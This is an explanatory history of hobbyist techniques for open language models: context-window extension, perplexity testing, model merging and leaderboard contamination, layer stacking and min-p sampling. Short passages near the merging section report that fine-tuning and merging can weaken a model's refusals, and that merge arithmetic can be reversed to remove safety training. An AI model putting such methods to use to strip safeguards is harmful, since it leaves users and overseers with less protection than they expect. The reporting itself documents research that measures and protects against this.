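θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the vector, b is a constant called the base, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. In the smallest LLaMA model, d is 128, which gives 64 dials, and b is 10,000. The fastest dial turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. The fast dials help the model tell neighbouring words apart, and the slow ones help with distant passages.

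LLaMA's training texts were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the slowest dial never turned more than about 14 degrees during training. At position 8,000 it reaches 53 degrees. When people fed LLaMA longer texts without any adjustment, its predictions became about as bad as those of an untrained model.

### Dividing the positions

In June 2023, a hobbyist called kaiokendev, who was training a fiction model named SuperHOT, published a remedy in a set of blog notes. The method divides every position by a constant, s. Stretching the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens requires s = 4, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000 and every dial stays within the range it covered in training. Some positions become fractions, which works because a dial can turn by any amount. Members of LocalLLaMA were soon trying the method.

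Meta published the same idea later that month. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) extended the context windows of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights to 32,768 tokens, using only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They also explained why dividing the position numbers works better than continuing to count past the training length. The scores that determine how much one token influences another can be small at every distance seen in training but enormous at longer distances. Between two familiar positions, the scores change smoothly, so they cannot move far from their familiar values. The paper's upper limit on the error is about 600 times smaller for interpolation than for continuing to count. This limit describes the worst case and does not predict how well an extended model will process text.

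Dividing also squeezes neighbouring words together. With s = 4, the fastest dial turns only 14 degrees per token instead of 57. This may explain a loss that Chen and colleagues found on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, which they thought might depend on close attention to word order. The smallest model's score fell from 76.1 to 73.2 when they stretched it to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7 at 32,768. (Their text puts the loss at 8,192 tokens at up to 2%, which is less than their own table shows.)

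### Changing the base

A LocalLLaMA member called bloc97 proposed a way round this shortly after Meta's paper came out, in a post titled *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. It implies that a network has trouble with fine distinctions when its input lacks fast-changing components, and dividing the positions slows exactly those components. The new method leaves the positions alone and replaces the base b with

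b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

For b = 10,000, d = 128 and s = 4, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016, and the new base is about 40,900. The change multiplies the speed of dial i by s^(−2i/(d−2)). The fastest dial (i = 0) has a multiplier of 1, so it still turns 57 degrees per token and neighbouring words remain easy to distinguish. The slowest (i = 63) turns at exactly one quarter of its original speed, the same as with interpolation. A dial in the middle slows by about half.

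bloc97 had worked out the formula "during lunch" and tested it on 40 long documents without any fine-tuning. The post also describes a less formal test. bloc97 pasted Meta's paper, about 6,200 tokens long, into a chatbot with a stretched window and asked questions about it. The chatbot correctly answered that Meta had fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, but gave a nonsensical figure for the 600-fold difference. bloc97 thought it had done pretty well, and expected fine-tuning to improve the method further, but had no resources to try.

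Another member, emozilla, then suggested adjusting s as the text grows. s stays at 1 until the text outgrows the original window, and from then on it equals the text's current length divided by the window's length. A short prompt therefore runs on the unmodified model with no loss of quality. This variant became known as Dynamic NTK.

The methods reached ordinary users through llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers. In *Implement customizable RoPE*, a contributor called jxy proposed letting users set both the divisor and the base, and cited kaiokendev, Meta and bloc97. Georgi Gerganov, who maintains the program, held off because new methods were "popping up by the hour", then accepted the change on 15 July. By then jxy had found that the window stretched less than the formula predicted. A base of 40,000 should have stretched it almost four times, but in jxy's limited tests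 it stretched about 2.6 times. The middle dials slow by less than s, so some still turn past the range they covered in training.

### Perplexity as the shared test

Nearly everyone in these discussions judged a method by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, with p(t) the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it,

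perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(t))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in seven has a perplexity of 7, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Hobbyists could calculate perplexity at home on any text, without human judges or a list of questions. The measure also revealed the original problem immediately. On a collection of old books, Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.20 for the smallest LLaMA at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096. Interpolation alone gave 16.10 at 8,192 tokens, and 200 steps of fine-tuning lowered this to 7.12.

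bloc97 soon had a second method, NTK-by-parts, and a contributor called cebtenzzre (2023) offered to add it to llama.cpp in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*. To compare it with the older ones, cebtenzzre ran a 4-bit copy of the smallest LLaMA on Wikipedia articles, with a window of 8,192 tokens and no fine-tuning.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dividing the positions | 10.39 |
| Changing the base, plus some dividing | 7.03 |
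| NTK-by-parts | 9.24 |

bloc97's first method seems to win easily, but the comparison wasn't even. The 7.03 comes from a mixture of both older methods, with settings that jxy had found by trial and error. The ranking also depended on the lack of fine-tuning. EleutherAI later explained that changing the base by bloc97's formula beats interpolation on an untouched model but does worse once both have had fine-tuning on long texts. bloc97's guess about fine-tuning had been wrong, at least in comparison with the simpler method.

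Mistakes in the code also affected the scores. In the autumn, Jeffrey Quesnelle, a developer of the newer method, found two bugs in cebtenzzre's implementation. Fixing the first bug lowered one of the implementation's scores from 8.11 to 7.02.

Even when the calculation is correct, the score depends on how the tester divides the text. cebtenzzre used separate blocks, so the model had little context at the start of each. bloc97 slid the window along the text, which gave most tokens a long preceding context, and pointed out that the two procedures measured different things under the same name. Other users read too much into small differences. One searched for the best base by comparing scores such as 5.3508 and 5.3529 on a single block of about 16,000 tokens, which is too little text for such a small difference to be meaningful.

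### From forum posts to YaRN

On 31 August cebtenzzre posted in the llama.cpp discussion that a paper on the new method had appeared, *YaRN*, by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023). Bowen Peng is bloc97 and Quesnelle is emozilla, and both listed their affiliation as Nous Research, a developer of open models. Their co-authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole.

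YaRN builds on NTK-by-parts, which adjusts each dial according to how many circles it completes within the original window. For LLaMA models, it leaves dials that complete more than 32 circles unchanged, slows those that complete less than one by the full factor s, and blends the two treatments for those in between. This preserves the fast dials and keeps the slowest within the range covered in training. Changing the base had left some of the slowest dials outside that range.

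YaRN also focuses the model's attention more sharply on relevant tokens. It multiplies the vectors that the model compares by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, which is about 1.14 for s = 4. Peng and colleagues found the formula by looking for the values that gave the lowest perplexity, so they used the hobbyists' favourite test to design the method as well as to evaluate it.

YaRN extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to about 131,000 with 600 steps of fine-tuning, on texts only half that long. By EleutherAI's account, the method drew on two Reddit posts and a code proposal on GitHub, and the paper added the sharpening of attention and a controlled comparison. The newsletter Latent Space undersold this work when it later wrote that Nous Research "famously turned a reddit comment into YaRN".

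### What perplexity misses

Much of a text can be predicted from the words just before each token, so a model can have a fairly low perplexity on a long document without using most of it. Gerganov raised this in October 2023, before accepting YaRN into llama.cpp, and asked whether a model with an extended context window could still recover information from the entire window. He also expected perplexity to fall as the window grew, because a model that uses the extra text should predict better.

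bloc97 answered with results from passkey retrieval. In this test, which Mohtashami and Jaggi devised in 2023, the model has to find a random number hidden in pages of repetitive filler. YaRN's longest models found it 99.4% of the time. Gerganov suspected that the test was too easy, and that a model which discarded old tokens to make room for new ones might pass it too. bloc97 replied that his group had tried something similar on another model, and that retrieval fell to 0% while perplexity stayed stable. Gerganov ran his own test, which also failed, and wrote, "So my expectation was not correct."

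Chen and colleagues had already used the passkey test in June, and their results show how poorly perplexity can reflect what a model is able to do. They fine-tuned one model on long texts without adjusting its positions. Its perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 7.69, not drastically worse than the 6.95 of a model with interpolated positions. But even after 10,000 training steps, it could retrieve the number from no more than 2,560 tokens back, while the interpolated model could retrieve it from across the full 8,192 tokens after only 200 steps. The bar was low, since a model had to succeed only one time in five at each distance. Perplexity was also a poor guide to the damage on short texts. The model that lost 11 points on BoolQ had a perplexity of 7.23 at 2,048 tokens, almost the same as the original's 7.20.

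*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) later explained part of this by deriving a minimum base for each window length. With a smaller base, a model may keep a low perplexity but fail to retrieve information from far back in the context. The paper calls this a superficial long-context capability.

Finding a number in filler is also much easier than understanding a report. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, a Meta paper from September 2023, Xiong, Liu and colleagues criticised earlier work for relying on perplexity and artificial tasks, and tested models on questions about stories and research papers instead. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, a YaRN model with seven billion weights scored 32.3 and Meta's model of the same size scored 43.2. On NarrativeQA the gap was one point. But Meta had trained its models on 400 billion further tokens, compared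 with roughly 2.5 billion for the YaRN model, so the scores are weak evidence about which way of handling positions is better.

Measures of usable context length have since moved towards accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, and it also tracks the longest input on which a model still gets 80% of answers right. Hobbyists still use perplexity to check whether their changes have damaged a model, though many now also report KL divergence.

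### Uptake and credit

Meta was the first big lab to release a model with a changed base. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, August 2023) describes raising Llama 2's base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, then fine-tuning the model on texts of 16,384 tokens, four times its original window. bloc97's formula would have given a base of about 40,900. Meta's models remained stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. A footnote in the January 2024 version names bloc97 and the LocalLLaMA forum, and describes the forum's proposal as concurrent with Meta's work.

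By contrast, Peng and colleagues' paper listed Code Llama as a model that uses NTK-aware interpolation and Qwen 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as one that uses emozilla's dynamic version. In a later conference poster, they also treated Meta's "adjusted base frequency" as another name for bloc97's method. The mechanism is the same, but Meta did not use bloc97's formula, and its much larger base may explain why its results differ from EleutherAI's. Xiong and colleagues found that changing the base worked slightly better than position interpolation after fine-tuning, with a perplexity on books of 6.323 compared with 6.341.

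Larger bases then became part of ordinary model design. Meta built Llama 3 with a base of 500,000 from the start. Researchers still use the forum's formula as a starting point for extending such models' context windows further, and they cite emozilla by username. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that the formula gave a base of about 4 million for extending Llama 3 to 64,000 tokens, but 8 million worked better. For 512,000 tokens the formula gave 64 million, and the final model used 128 million. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) applies the same formula to models that read images as well as text, and reports that the increase it gave, from 1 million to 4 million, was enough.

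By 2026, researchers were treating the hobbyists' and labs' methods as one family. *CoPE* (2026) describes interpolation, YaRN and a later method called LongRoPE with a single formula. The methods differ only in how much they slow each of the rotations that encode a token's position. LongRoPE chooses those amounts by searching for values that give low perplexity.

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) gets some of this history wrong. It credits bloc97, Peng's group and Chen's group with extending Llama 2's context window to 32,000 tokens by raising the model's rotary base to about 500,000. But Chen's group did not change the base, and both they and bloc97 worked with the original LLaMA.

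### Who was first

kaiokendev has the earliest public claim to interpolation for these models. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper, where they wrote that they had learned of the blog "right before our release". They had probably reached the idea independently, since by then they had fine-tuned models with up to 65 billion weights on as many as 128 specialised processors, which takes time to arrange. The idea had a precedent as well. In 2021 Dosovitskiy and colleagues had interpolated positions in an image model so that it could handle larger pictures.

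bloc97 published the change of base about two months before Code Llama came out. Meta's description of its own work as concurrent is plausible, because the company must have started training those models well before their release, but outsiders cannot check when its researchers had the idea. At least one team at Meta knew of LocalLLaMA's experiments by June. Dynamic scaling and NTK-by-parts have a simpler history, since both appeared first in hobbyists' public posts.

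The hobbyists had found a way to make models more capable, but their work didn't show whether the models were safe. Extending a context window usually involves fine-tuning on harmless text, and a few months later Qi and colleagues showed that such fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's refusals. Xiong and colleagues ran safety tests on their long-context models and found them largely as safe as Llama 2.

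## Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but few people choose a model by it. From 2023 to 2025, modifiers competed for a high average on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking whose scores appeared on Hartford's model cards. Merged models took many of its top places in late 2023, but many of their scores turned out to be inflated. Other leaderboard users did much of the work of finding out why.

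### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, the merge has weights

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is A's share. Take two imaginary models with three weights each, (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), and let α be 0.75. The first weight of the merge is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the full list is (0.7, 0, 0.5). The parents agree on the third weight, so it survives. On the second they pull in opposite directions and cancel out.

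Averaging two models' weights works best when both are fine-tunes of the same base model, because most of their weights are still close together. Models trained separately from scratch may store the same knowledge in different places, and their average is usually useless.

Plain averaging can also shrink the weights. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which was popular with hobbyists in late 2023, avoids this by following the arc between the two points. The midpoint of that arc is (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1.

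A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights. Adding the task vectors of several fine-tunes to the base model can produce a model that does all their tasks, and subtracting one can weaken a skill or habit.

Another kind of merge stacks layers, the successive stages of a language model's calculations, instead of averaging models. A modifier can copy some of the layers from one or more models and stack them to make a model with more layers.

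Academics published the averaging methods before the hobby began. *Model soups* (2022) reported that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often produced a better model than the best single version, and that the averaged model took no more compute to run. Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Hobbyists contributed convenient software, chiefly Charles Goddard's mergekit, and tried a very large number of merges.

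### How the leaderboard scored models

Hugging Face built the leaderboard after its researchers tried to reproduce other people's published scores and found it nearly impossible, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, also from Hugging Face, explains that the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's testing software whenever the company's computers were idle.

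By late 2023 the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers general knowledge, and GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. All the questions and answers were public.

A home computer can average two models of seven billion weights in minutes, and Hugging Face paid for the testing. A modifier could therefore try merges by the hundred, and anyone who tests many models and keeps the best will tend to overestimate it. Suppose someone makes 100 merges, each of which would answer 65% of questions like GSM8K's correctly in the long run. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

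√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,319) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would score about 68.3% and be no better than the others. Its bonus would be about two points after ten attempts and four after a thousand.

Averaging six benchmarks reduces the noise, and by the same calculation the best of 100 merges gains just over one point. Merges of the same parents would gain less, because they make many of the same mistakes. But even one point mattered near the top of the leaderboard. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 74.20 for its model, ahead of 73.60 for Qwen 72B, which is almost seven times as large.

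This kind of luck doesn't carry over to new test questions. The leaderboard reused the same questions, so a lucky merge kept its score, and other modifiers chose it as a parent for new merges.

### Contamination passed from parent to merge

Models with seven billion weights ranked above models with 70 billion, which luck could not explain. One user downloaded the seventh-ranked merge and reported that it was "awful" and failed to follow basic instructions. In *Discussion thread*, clefourrier replied for Hugging Face that such concerns were legitimate and that the team was looking at ways to detect contamination.

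In December 2023, users gave a better explanation in the thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Modifiers used both datasets to train models to prefer better answers over worse ones, and both contained questions from TruthfulQA. One user used model cards to trace the origins of ten suspect models near the top of the ranking. LeoScorpius was a fine-tune trained on Nectar. A merge called Trinity included LeoScorpius, a model called go-bruins was based on Trinity, and another merge included go-bruins. The later models could therefore inherit the contamination even if their makers never used the contaminated data.

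Two of the ten accusations were wrong, those against SOLAR and a fine-tune based on it. Upstage, the South Korean company that made SOLAR, had trained it on a version of the data without the TruthfulQA questions. SaylorTwift, who led Hugging Face's work on contamination, tested the reported models and confirmed that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face then flagged models it considered contaminated and hid them from the leaderboard's default view.

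Few people seem to have intended to cheat. In *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard*, a user described people who never read the discussions, merged the highest-scoring models and got an even higher score. This method of selection led them to merge contaminated models, so contamination could spread without anyone knowing.

The best-documented case of suspected contamination spreading through merges is Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its parent was a merge that included a model suspected of contamination, and modifiers used Marcoroni in many merges before its makers deleted it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user called rishiraj argued that its descendants still filled the leaderboard and obscured the work of people who had trained clean models. Another participant traced its descendants through four generations to NeuralBeagle14,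 a popular model by Maxime Labonne, who had taught many hobbyists to merge. Labonne accepted the criticism and wrote, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models". He asked for all such models to be flagged, including his own, and started again from other parent models.

The evidence against Marcoroni itself was circumstantial. Another user pointed out that Hugging Face had not flagged Marcoroni or the parent model named in the complaint. Hugging Face usually didn't investigate models that had already disappeared.

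### A test with an uncertain threshold

The test for contamination was less settled than the flags suggested. It came from work by Shi and colleagues on detecting training data. A text that a model has never seen usually contains a few tokens it finds very improbable, while a text it has memorised contains fewer. The program that ran the test compared a suspect model with a reference model, usually the one it was built on, and gave a score between 0 and 1 for each benchmark. According to the program's instructions, a model scoring above 0.85 had very likely trained on the benchmark.

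The user Mihaiii ran the program on a model trained on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and got 0.96 for GSM8K. Mihaiii then tested a model that nobody suspected of contamination and got 0.80. Either this model was contaminated too, or the threshold was too close to what a clean model might score. Another user found that changing the reference model changed the results considerably. clefourrier agreed that the threshold was "quite empirical", meaning it came from trial and error.

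It was also unclear what should count as contamination. MetaMath used reworded problems from GSM8K. A user objected that these were presumably rewordings of the training problems, which anyone may use, not the test problems. clefourrier answered that some of GSM8K's test problems were already close rewordings of its training problems, so the model might still have had an unfair advantage.

Later accusers overinterpreted their results even more. In *FLAG*, fblgit compared two versions of a company's model, got a result of 0.29 and reported it as a 29% increase in contamination, though nothing in the program's instructions supported reading a number so far below 0.85 that way. Hugging Face had earlier flagged one of fblgit's own models. Another complaint titled *FLAG* relied on weak evidence, a gap of about one point on a different test: the accused model scored 38.8, the original Qwen model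 37.5 and the accuser's own model 37.4.

### Were the merges any good?

Some users preferred the contaminated models. One used go-bruins for fantasy role-play and found it better than models three or four times its size. Another praised its sense of humour and grasp of emotions. A frequent tester called Phil337 also liked it, but it got nearly all of his hard questions wrong, while a larger model, Mixtral, got most of them right. He estimated go-bruins' real score at about 66, not 75. Hugging Face replied that contamination might not matter to someone who wanted fantasy dialogue, since the leaderboard didn't measure that.

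In a thread about the treatment of merges, Phil337 estimated from his own private questions that a fine-tune scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring 76. If he was right, the merges' scores were about nine points too high, and luck would explain only a small part of that. He suspected that every model had a little contamination and that merging added it together. Averaging should dilute what one parent has memorised, but a merge could still inherit one parent's advantage on TruthfulQA and the other's on GSM8K. Nobody in the thread tested his theory.

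### Hiding the merges

Hugging Face began hiding merged models by default in early 2024, whether or not anyone had accused them of contamination. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that this put honest merges, including several that had reached first place, in the same category as flagged and deleted models. Hugging Face replied that it was almost impossible to know what had gone into a merge of merges of deleted models. It had also seen that after several rounds of merging and fine-tuning, models often did worse in use than their scores suggested.

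The filter relied on modifiers tagging their own models. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, the volunteer adamo1139 listed 13 models that lacked the tag, after tracing the merges in their ancestry. Hugging Face's own flagging also caught models that weren't merges, reportedly including Mistral's official Mixtral Instruct. adamo1139 noticed that some people had stopped describing how they made their models, which protected them from being flagged by volunteers or by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could set a minimum length for model cards but could not force anyone to write them truthfully. The company thought hobbyists were following the example of large developers, which were disclosing less about their models.

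### A second version, then retirement

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks with harder ones, which cover expert knowledge, competition mathematics, long puzzles and following precise instructions. By then it had evaluated about 7,500 models. It named GSM8K and TruthfulQA as the old benchmarks most affected by contamination.

The second version also corrected for guessing. It converted each multiple-choice score to

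normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

and treated anything below chance as zero. On a test with two options per question, a raw score of 52 becomes 4. Under this rule, GPT-4chan's multiple-choice result on TruthfulQA, which was no better than guessing, would have counted for nothing.

Hugging Face still allowed merges, and it now let users vote on which models to test first and gave priority to a hand-picked list of useful ones. Some models near the top had been through more than 20 successive rounds of merging or fine-tuning. The old disputes continued. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported that people were submitting merges as ordinary models even when the models were labelled as merges in their own descriptions. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that merged models "tend to have scores higher than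 their actual performance".

The leaderboard closed in March 2025, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. burtenshaw announced the retirement and recommended several specialised rankings instead, starting with Chatbot Arena. One hobbyist protested that the replacements mostly ranked the big developers' models and left people like him nowhere to compare their own.

Chatbot Arena also had a selection problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper partly by researchers at Cohere, a competing developer, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was not surprised that companies which could submit dozens of models and pick the highest scorers ended up at the top. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* countered that the bias vanishes quickly because visitors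 keep casting new votes. New votes do correct for lucky scores, which the Open LLM Leaderboard could not do with its fixed questions, but they don't correct for choosing a model because it suits voters' tastes, such as a liking for bulleted lists.

Hugging Face introduced a more direct successor, Community Evals, in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), benchmark maintainers can now host their leaderboards on the site, which collects results from individual models' pages. Anyone can propose a result, and a badge marks those shown to be reproducible. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) says the change was needed because different sources report different scores for the same model and the best models now exceed 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K. The new system makes scores easier to check but doesn't rule out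 contamination, since a model trained on the test questions can reproduce its score perfectly. At least one hobbyist leaderboard addresses contamination more directly by keeping its test questions private.

### From Goliath to SOLAR

In November 2023, a modifier called alpindale stacked layers from two fine-tunes of Llama 2, each with 70 billion weights, to make a model with about 120 billion. The model was usable even though stacking seems less likely to work than averaging, since it gives a layer input that it never received in training. OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) credits Goddard for the software and another modifier, Undi95, for help with the proportions.

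Upstage published SOLAR the following month. Kim and colleagues made two copies of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then joined the remaining layers into a 48-layer model. Layers 9 to 24 appear twice. Joining two complete copies would have fed the output of layer 32 into layer 1. In SOLAR, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, and they expected further training to repair this join more easily. They removed eight layers from each copy mainly because of hardware limits and did not establish that eight was the best number.

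The stacked model was worse than Mistral 7B until Upstage trained it further. It then averaged 66.04 on the leaderboard's benchmarks, compared with 60.97 for Mistral 7B. This comparison can't show how much the extra layers helped, because Mistral 7B did not get the extra training.

A footnote in the SOLAR paper links to a model by Undi95 and says that someone "in the community" had concurrently developed the same way of stacking. Mistral 7B had come out only in late September, so both sides must have worked within about three months of each other. Undi95's model was public by the time the paper appeared, but nothing in the paper suggests that Upstage got the idea from it. The practice of building a larger network from a smaller trained one is older than either model. *LESA* (2025) traces it back to Net2Net, which Chen and colleagues published in 2015.

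In mid-2024, David Noel Ng topped the second version of the leaderboard with a stacked model. He repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. He first explained the method in full in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026). The longer model improved on all six benchmarks, according to his summary for a programmers' forum, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026). Repeating a single layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concluded that training forms groups of layers that work only as a unit. He also noted that the top four models on the leaderboard in 2026 were descended from his, though the ranking had been frozen since the previous March.

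Formal research supports the general finding but not every detail. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often got a significant improvement by repeating the first layers once or twice, with or without further training. They copied only the attention part of each layer, which compares tokens with one another, and this may be why their results differ from Ng's. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes copying the layers that changed their input least. Before any further training, the enlarged model scored about as well as the original. This suggests that stacking can work because a layer that makes only small changes does little damage when it runs twice.

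### How labs use merging

Upstage also averaged models while making the chat version of SOLAR. It published the scores of the parent models and the merges side by side, each an average over the leaderboard's six benchmarks.

| Models averaged | First parent | Second parent | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 70.03 | 70.88 | 71.11 |
| Then trained on preferred answers | 73.06 | 73.42 | 73.21 |
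| Final candidates | 73.73 | 73.28 | 74.00 |

Two of the merges beat both parents by about a quarter of a point, and one scored between them. Kim and colleagues concluded that merging helps when the parents have different strengths. The final candidates fit this explanation, since one was much better at arithmetic and the other at most of the remaining tests. But the gains are smaller than the expected noise in such averages, so they are only weak evidence. Three different weightings and SLERP all gave scores between 73.93 and 74.05, so the exact method hardly mattered.

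Larger labs merge models too. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 (2024) describes averaging models from training runs with different settings, and Cohere's report on Command A (2025) describes training specialist models separately and then merging them. Neither report is good evidence that the labs learned merging from hobbyists. Google's report cites work by Google researchers, and the academic papers on averaging were public from 2022. Upstage's paper mentions mergekit only to say that the company had written its own software instead. The influence of academic papers on the tools that hobbyists used is better documented.

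### Merges and safety

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, posted in June 2024, Hammoud and colleagues applied several popular merging methods to models with different specialities and measured the merges' skill and safety. The merges inherited their parents' expertise but also any tendency to comply with harmful requests, which fits Lin and colleagues' later finding that merges mostly behave like their parents. To address this, the researchers generated examples of safe behaviour and of each speciality, and used both to choose how much each parent should contribute, treating safety as another skill to preserve.

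A merge can also become less safe when neither parent is an uncensored model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models with their own base models in varying proportions. On a test of toxic language, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off at roughly 43% to 60%, about where the base models scored. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one of the models. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the base models are already public. But a merge may be more useful than a base model, which merely continues text, if it keeps the chat model's ability to follow instructions and loses some of its refusals.

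Merging can also protect refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged a chat model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This reduced the accidental loss of safety that Qi and colleagues had found in 2023, and the models still improved at their new tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can use the same arithmetic in reverse to remove a model's safety training.

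Leaderboard users had shown part of this before Hammoud and colleagues did. In December 2023 they showed that a merge can inherit a hidden defect from a parent and pass it on through several generations of models whose makers know nothing about it. But they were tracking test answers. In those disputes they didn't ask whether merges also inherited a willingness to help with harm, and none of the leaderboard's six benchmarks measured that. People who merged uncensored models presumably expected the results to be uncensored too. Hammoud and colleagues' paper seems to be the first public measurement of the effect, and it addressed the people with most reason to care, those who wanted a parent's expertise and had not thought to check whether it refused harmful requests.

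## Min-p sampling and popularity as evidence

Modifiers also argued about how best to run a model. Min-p sampling, a method that came from the hobby, changes how a program picks words from a model's predictions without changing the model's weights. Its supporters judged it much as they judged fine-tunes and merges, by trying it, comparing scores and noticing what other people used. Reviewers at a leading conference later counted its popularity in its favour.

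### Choosing the next token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate procedure, the sampler, chooses one. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives more variety, but sometimes selects one of the thousands of improbable tokens, which can derail the reply.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

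pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the likeliest tokens, and a higher one evens out the probabilities. People usually find a good value by trial and error, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of sampling methods.

Truncation samplers discard the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction f of the top token's:

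pᵢ ≥ f × p_max

Suppose f is 0.1 and the model is fairly confident, giving its top token a probability of 0.5. The next two tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and twenty others have 0.01 each. Min-p's cut-off is 0.05, so it keeps three tokens. Top-p at 0.9 keeps thirteen, because the total reaches 0.9 only when ten of the improbable tokens are included. When the model is uncertain and the top token has a probability of only 0.05, min-p's cut-off falls to 0.005. If twenty tokens tie at 0.05, min-p keeps them all, while top-p arbitrarily drops two.

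The difference matters most at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presented min-p to researchers, gives the example of a sentence about a rainbow that should end with the word "light". The model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p raises the latter to 38.2%. Min-p leaves two candidates, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%.

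However, a min-p of 0.1 is not equivalent to a top-p of 0.9. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7% and 3%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three, while a min-p of 0.1 keeps only the first. A fair comparison therefore has to try several settings of each.

### From a forum to a conference

In autumn 2023, kalomaze, Gerganov and cebtenzzre added min-p to llama.cpp (*samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*) and switched it on by default, with a fraction of 0.05. The idea is credited in the code to kalomaze, a hobbyist. In earlier academic work, Li and colleagues had used the same cut-off as one part of a method that contrasts a strong model's predictions with a weak one's. kalomaze used the cut-off alone, which made the method much simpler.

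When kalomaze explained min-p to LocalLLaMA that November, he offered a few worked examples and some sample outputs as evidence. Users replied with impressions: one enjoyed using it to write stories, while another got chaotic text and was advised to check that all the other samplers were off. Because there were so many settings and no agreed test, supporters could always blame a bad result on the settings.

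Other programs soon added min-p. In February 2024, *add min_p sampling parameter* (Barrera and Van Bortel, 2024) added it to GPT4All, another program for home computers. In *Min P Sampler Should be Available*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum called the company's sampling options "beyond antiquated" and predicted that min-p would "probably improve generation quality a bunch".

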